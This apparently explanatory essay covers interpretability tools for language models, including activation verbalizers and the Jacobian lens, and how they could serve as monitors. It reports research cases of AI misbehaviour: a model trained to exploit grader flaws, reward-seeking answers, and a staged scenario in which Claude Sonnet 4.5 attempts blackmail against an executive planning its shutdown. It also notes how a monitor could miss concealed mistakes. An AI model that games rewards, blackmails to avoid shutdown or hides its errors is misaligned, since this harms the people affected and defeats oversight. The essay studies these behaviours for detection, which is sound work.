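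Researchers can check a claim about the passage by reading the passage. To test claims about the model's computation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They changed the explanation's references from rabbits to mice, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited explanations, and used the difference to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were incoherent.

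Another experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't contain the new answer. A user asked the model for an odd number, but according to its instructions even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering the model to match made odd numbers much more common. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

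The tool has also helped researchers find a fault in a model's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

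In a harder test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it. One supposed flaw was that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the grader. The verbalizer's prose explanations sometimes linked the chocolate to a known flaw in grading systems, and agents that could read them were more successful. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so its explanations may have come partly from what that model had learned about the supposed flaws, rather than only from the activations.

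Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible to put into words. A model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each token it explains, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million.

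### Reading the words a model is ready to use

A cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words instead of prose. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, now and later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 passages, so that it reflects what the activations generally lead the model to say and not their use in one passage. The readout is then

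word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the list of activations, J is the average effect, and W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into word scores. The other two operations rescale the numbers and turn them into probabilities.

When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are much better evidence for a label than its fit with the text, because the answer changes to match the new label.

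The directions that the lens can name account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a large effect on the model's answers. When the researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and swapped only the nameable part of its representation for another sport's, the new sport reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else did so in only 5%, even at the same strength. The share of the variation that a tool recovers is therefore a poor measure of its value, because a prose explanation that recovers 70% could still omit the part that most affects the model's answers.

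The lens also shows how far apart reading a concept and using it can be:

| Task | Does the lens show the relevant concept? | Does swapping the concept change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Yes | Yes, to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No, the text stays Spanish |
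| State the length of a line of text | Yes | Yes |
| Continue text with lines of the same length | No | No, the lines still break in the right place |

"Spanish" is readable during the third task, but the model doesn't use that representation to write Spanish. In the last task, the model must keep track of line length somehow, yet no number appears in the lens. Sentiment classification seems similar. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest nameable directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. The model classified sentiment almost as accurately as before, but its accuracy fell sharply on questions that required an unspoken step. The word "positive" in the lens would therefore be poor evidence of how the model had classified a review.

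The lens has other limitations. It names only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such tools, announced a "Better Jacobian Lens" in October 2026.

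### Could models use concepts that people lack?

Both tools describe activations in human words, which would be a serious limitation if models also used distinctions that no human concept captures. Pierucci and colleagues call these xeno-representations and argue for them partly by counting possible distinctions. Any set of internal states defines a possible distinction between the states in the set and the rest, so a network with N states has 2ᴺ possible distinctions. If N is infinite, there are more distinctions than finite descriptions.

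Real networks have a finite number of states, but the possible distinctions among them are still enormously numerous. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ possible distinctions. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives only about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ different texts of 100 characters, so most distinctions among the states of even this tiny network would need a longer description.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to a box of ten light switches. Nearly all the distinctions are arbitrary lists of states that neither the box nor a trained network would ever use. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question. The argument shows that human descriptions can't cover every possible distinction, but not how many of the uncovered ones matter.

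They would require a candidate to be a structure that researchers can find repeatedly, that changes the model's behaviour consistently when researchers intervene on it, and that resists any stable description. One of their examples, all of which are hypothetical, is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids its expected ending, and a legal exception that changes the meaning of a rule. "Broken expectation" roughly describes all three, but the feature might follow a more exact pattern that people have never needed to recognise.

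Existing research offers a few weak candidates for concepts that people cannot form. Gemma's use of "lack" to mean something like a short answer had a measurable effect that nobody could explain, and some of the Jacobian lens's lists are equally puzzling. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those lists are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful content that they failed to recognise. Even if a feature met all the requirements, someone might later find the right description for it, as happened with eosinophilic asthma. It is hard to show by experiment that people are incapable of forming a concept.

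The failure to find clear examples of useful distinctions without human names isn't strong evidence against them, because most probes start from a human label and researchers usually value a sparse autoencoder's features for being easy to name. Pierucci and colleagues argue that such methods find familiar concepts partly because they search for them. That seems right, and training the verbalizer on imagined human-style summaries probably adds to the bias. We can reasonably expect some useful distinctions to lack names, but nobody yet knows whether they are common or important.

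### Judging a name by its use

One alternative to asking whether a name is true is pragmatic interpretability, a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues that Joshi and colleagues discuss. Researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal and judge a method by how well it does on them. The Russian replies are a good example in favour of this approach. The explanations pointed to faulty data that anyone could inspect, so nobody had to prove that the model computed with the concept "Russian".

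Those who favor causal variables reply that success on a test matters only if the test rules out explanations that would fail later. The topic probe for restaurants and plumbers, for example, would pass any pragmatic test that used the original reviews. Joshi and colleagues cite real cases in which probes built on sparse-autoencoder features failed when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

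How much a researcher needs to know about a model's features depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier needs features that separate the two classes, even if each feature mixes several concepts. Steering may need only the group of directions that carries a concept. Changing one fact without disturbing others requires separating the individual elements. A company that sorts customer emails can therefore accept a vaguer meaning of "sentiment" than one that edits a model's internal values.

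The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. A pragmatist who tests a sentiment filter on text from happy plumbing customers is gathering the evidence a causal researcher would want. The positions differ most when nobody can build such a test, as when a theft from the vault fools every observer. In such cases the causal side has the better argument, although its guarantees depend on assumptions that are also hard to check.

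### A monitor with only one kind of vocabulary

A monitor limited to human labels can give staff warnings they understand. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything. A supervisor who saw them would know what to look for in the conversation.

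But the same monitor could miss harmful behavior that training had made routine. A model might conceal its mistakes as automatically as it breaks lines at the right length, with no word like "secret" appearing in the lens. It might also rely on a distinction that no label on the watch list covers. In either case, the log would show no warning, and staff might take that as evidence of safety. A label that merged two concepts would instead produce false warnings about harmless conversations that shared a topic with harmful ones.

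A monitor limited to unnamed features could catch some of these cases. If feature 4,817 reliably rose before a model damaged a customer's files, the company could stop the model whenever that feature rose. But staff wouldn't know whether a new alarm meant the same danger or something harmless, and they couldn't give the customer a reason for the interruption.

Correcting the model would also be riskier without names. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail scenario. When the researchers suppressed directions with such names, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The names gave them a reason to expect this, since a model that no longer represented the scenario as artificial might behave differently. An engineer who knew the directions only by number could suppress them for another purpose, such as keeping a chatbot in character, and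 have no reason to test for blackmail.

Even this monitor would depend on a human concept of damage, because someone has to decide which outcomes qualify before anyone can learn which features precede them. If nobody had thought to record a kind of harm, the company would have no way to choose which of its thousands of numbered features to watch for it.
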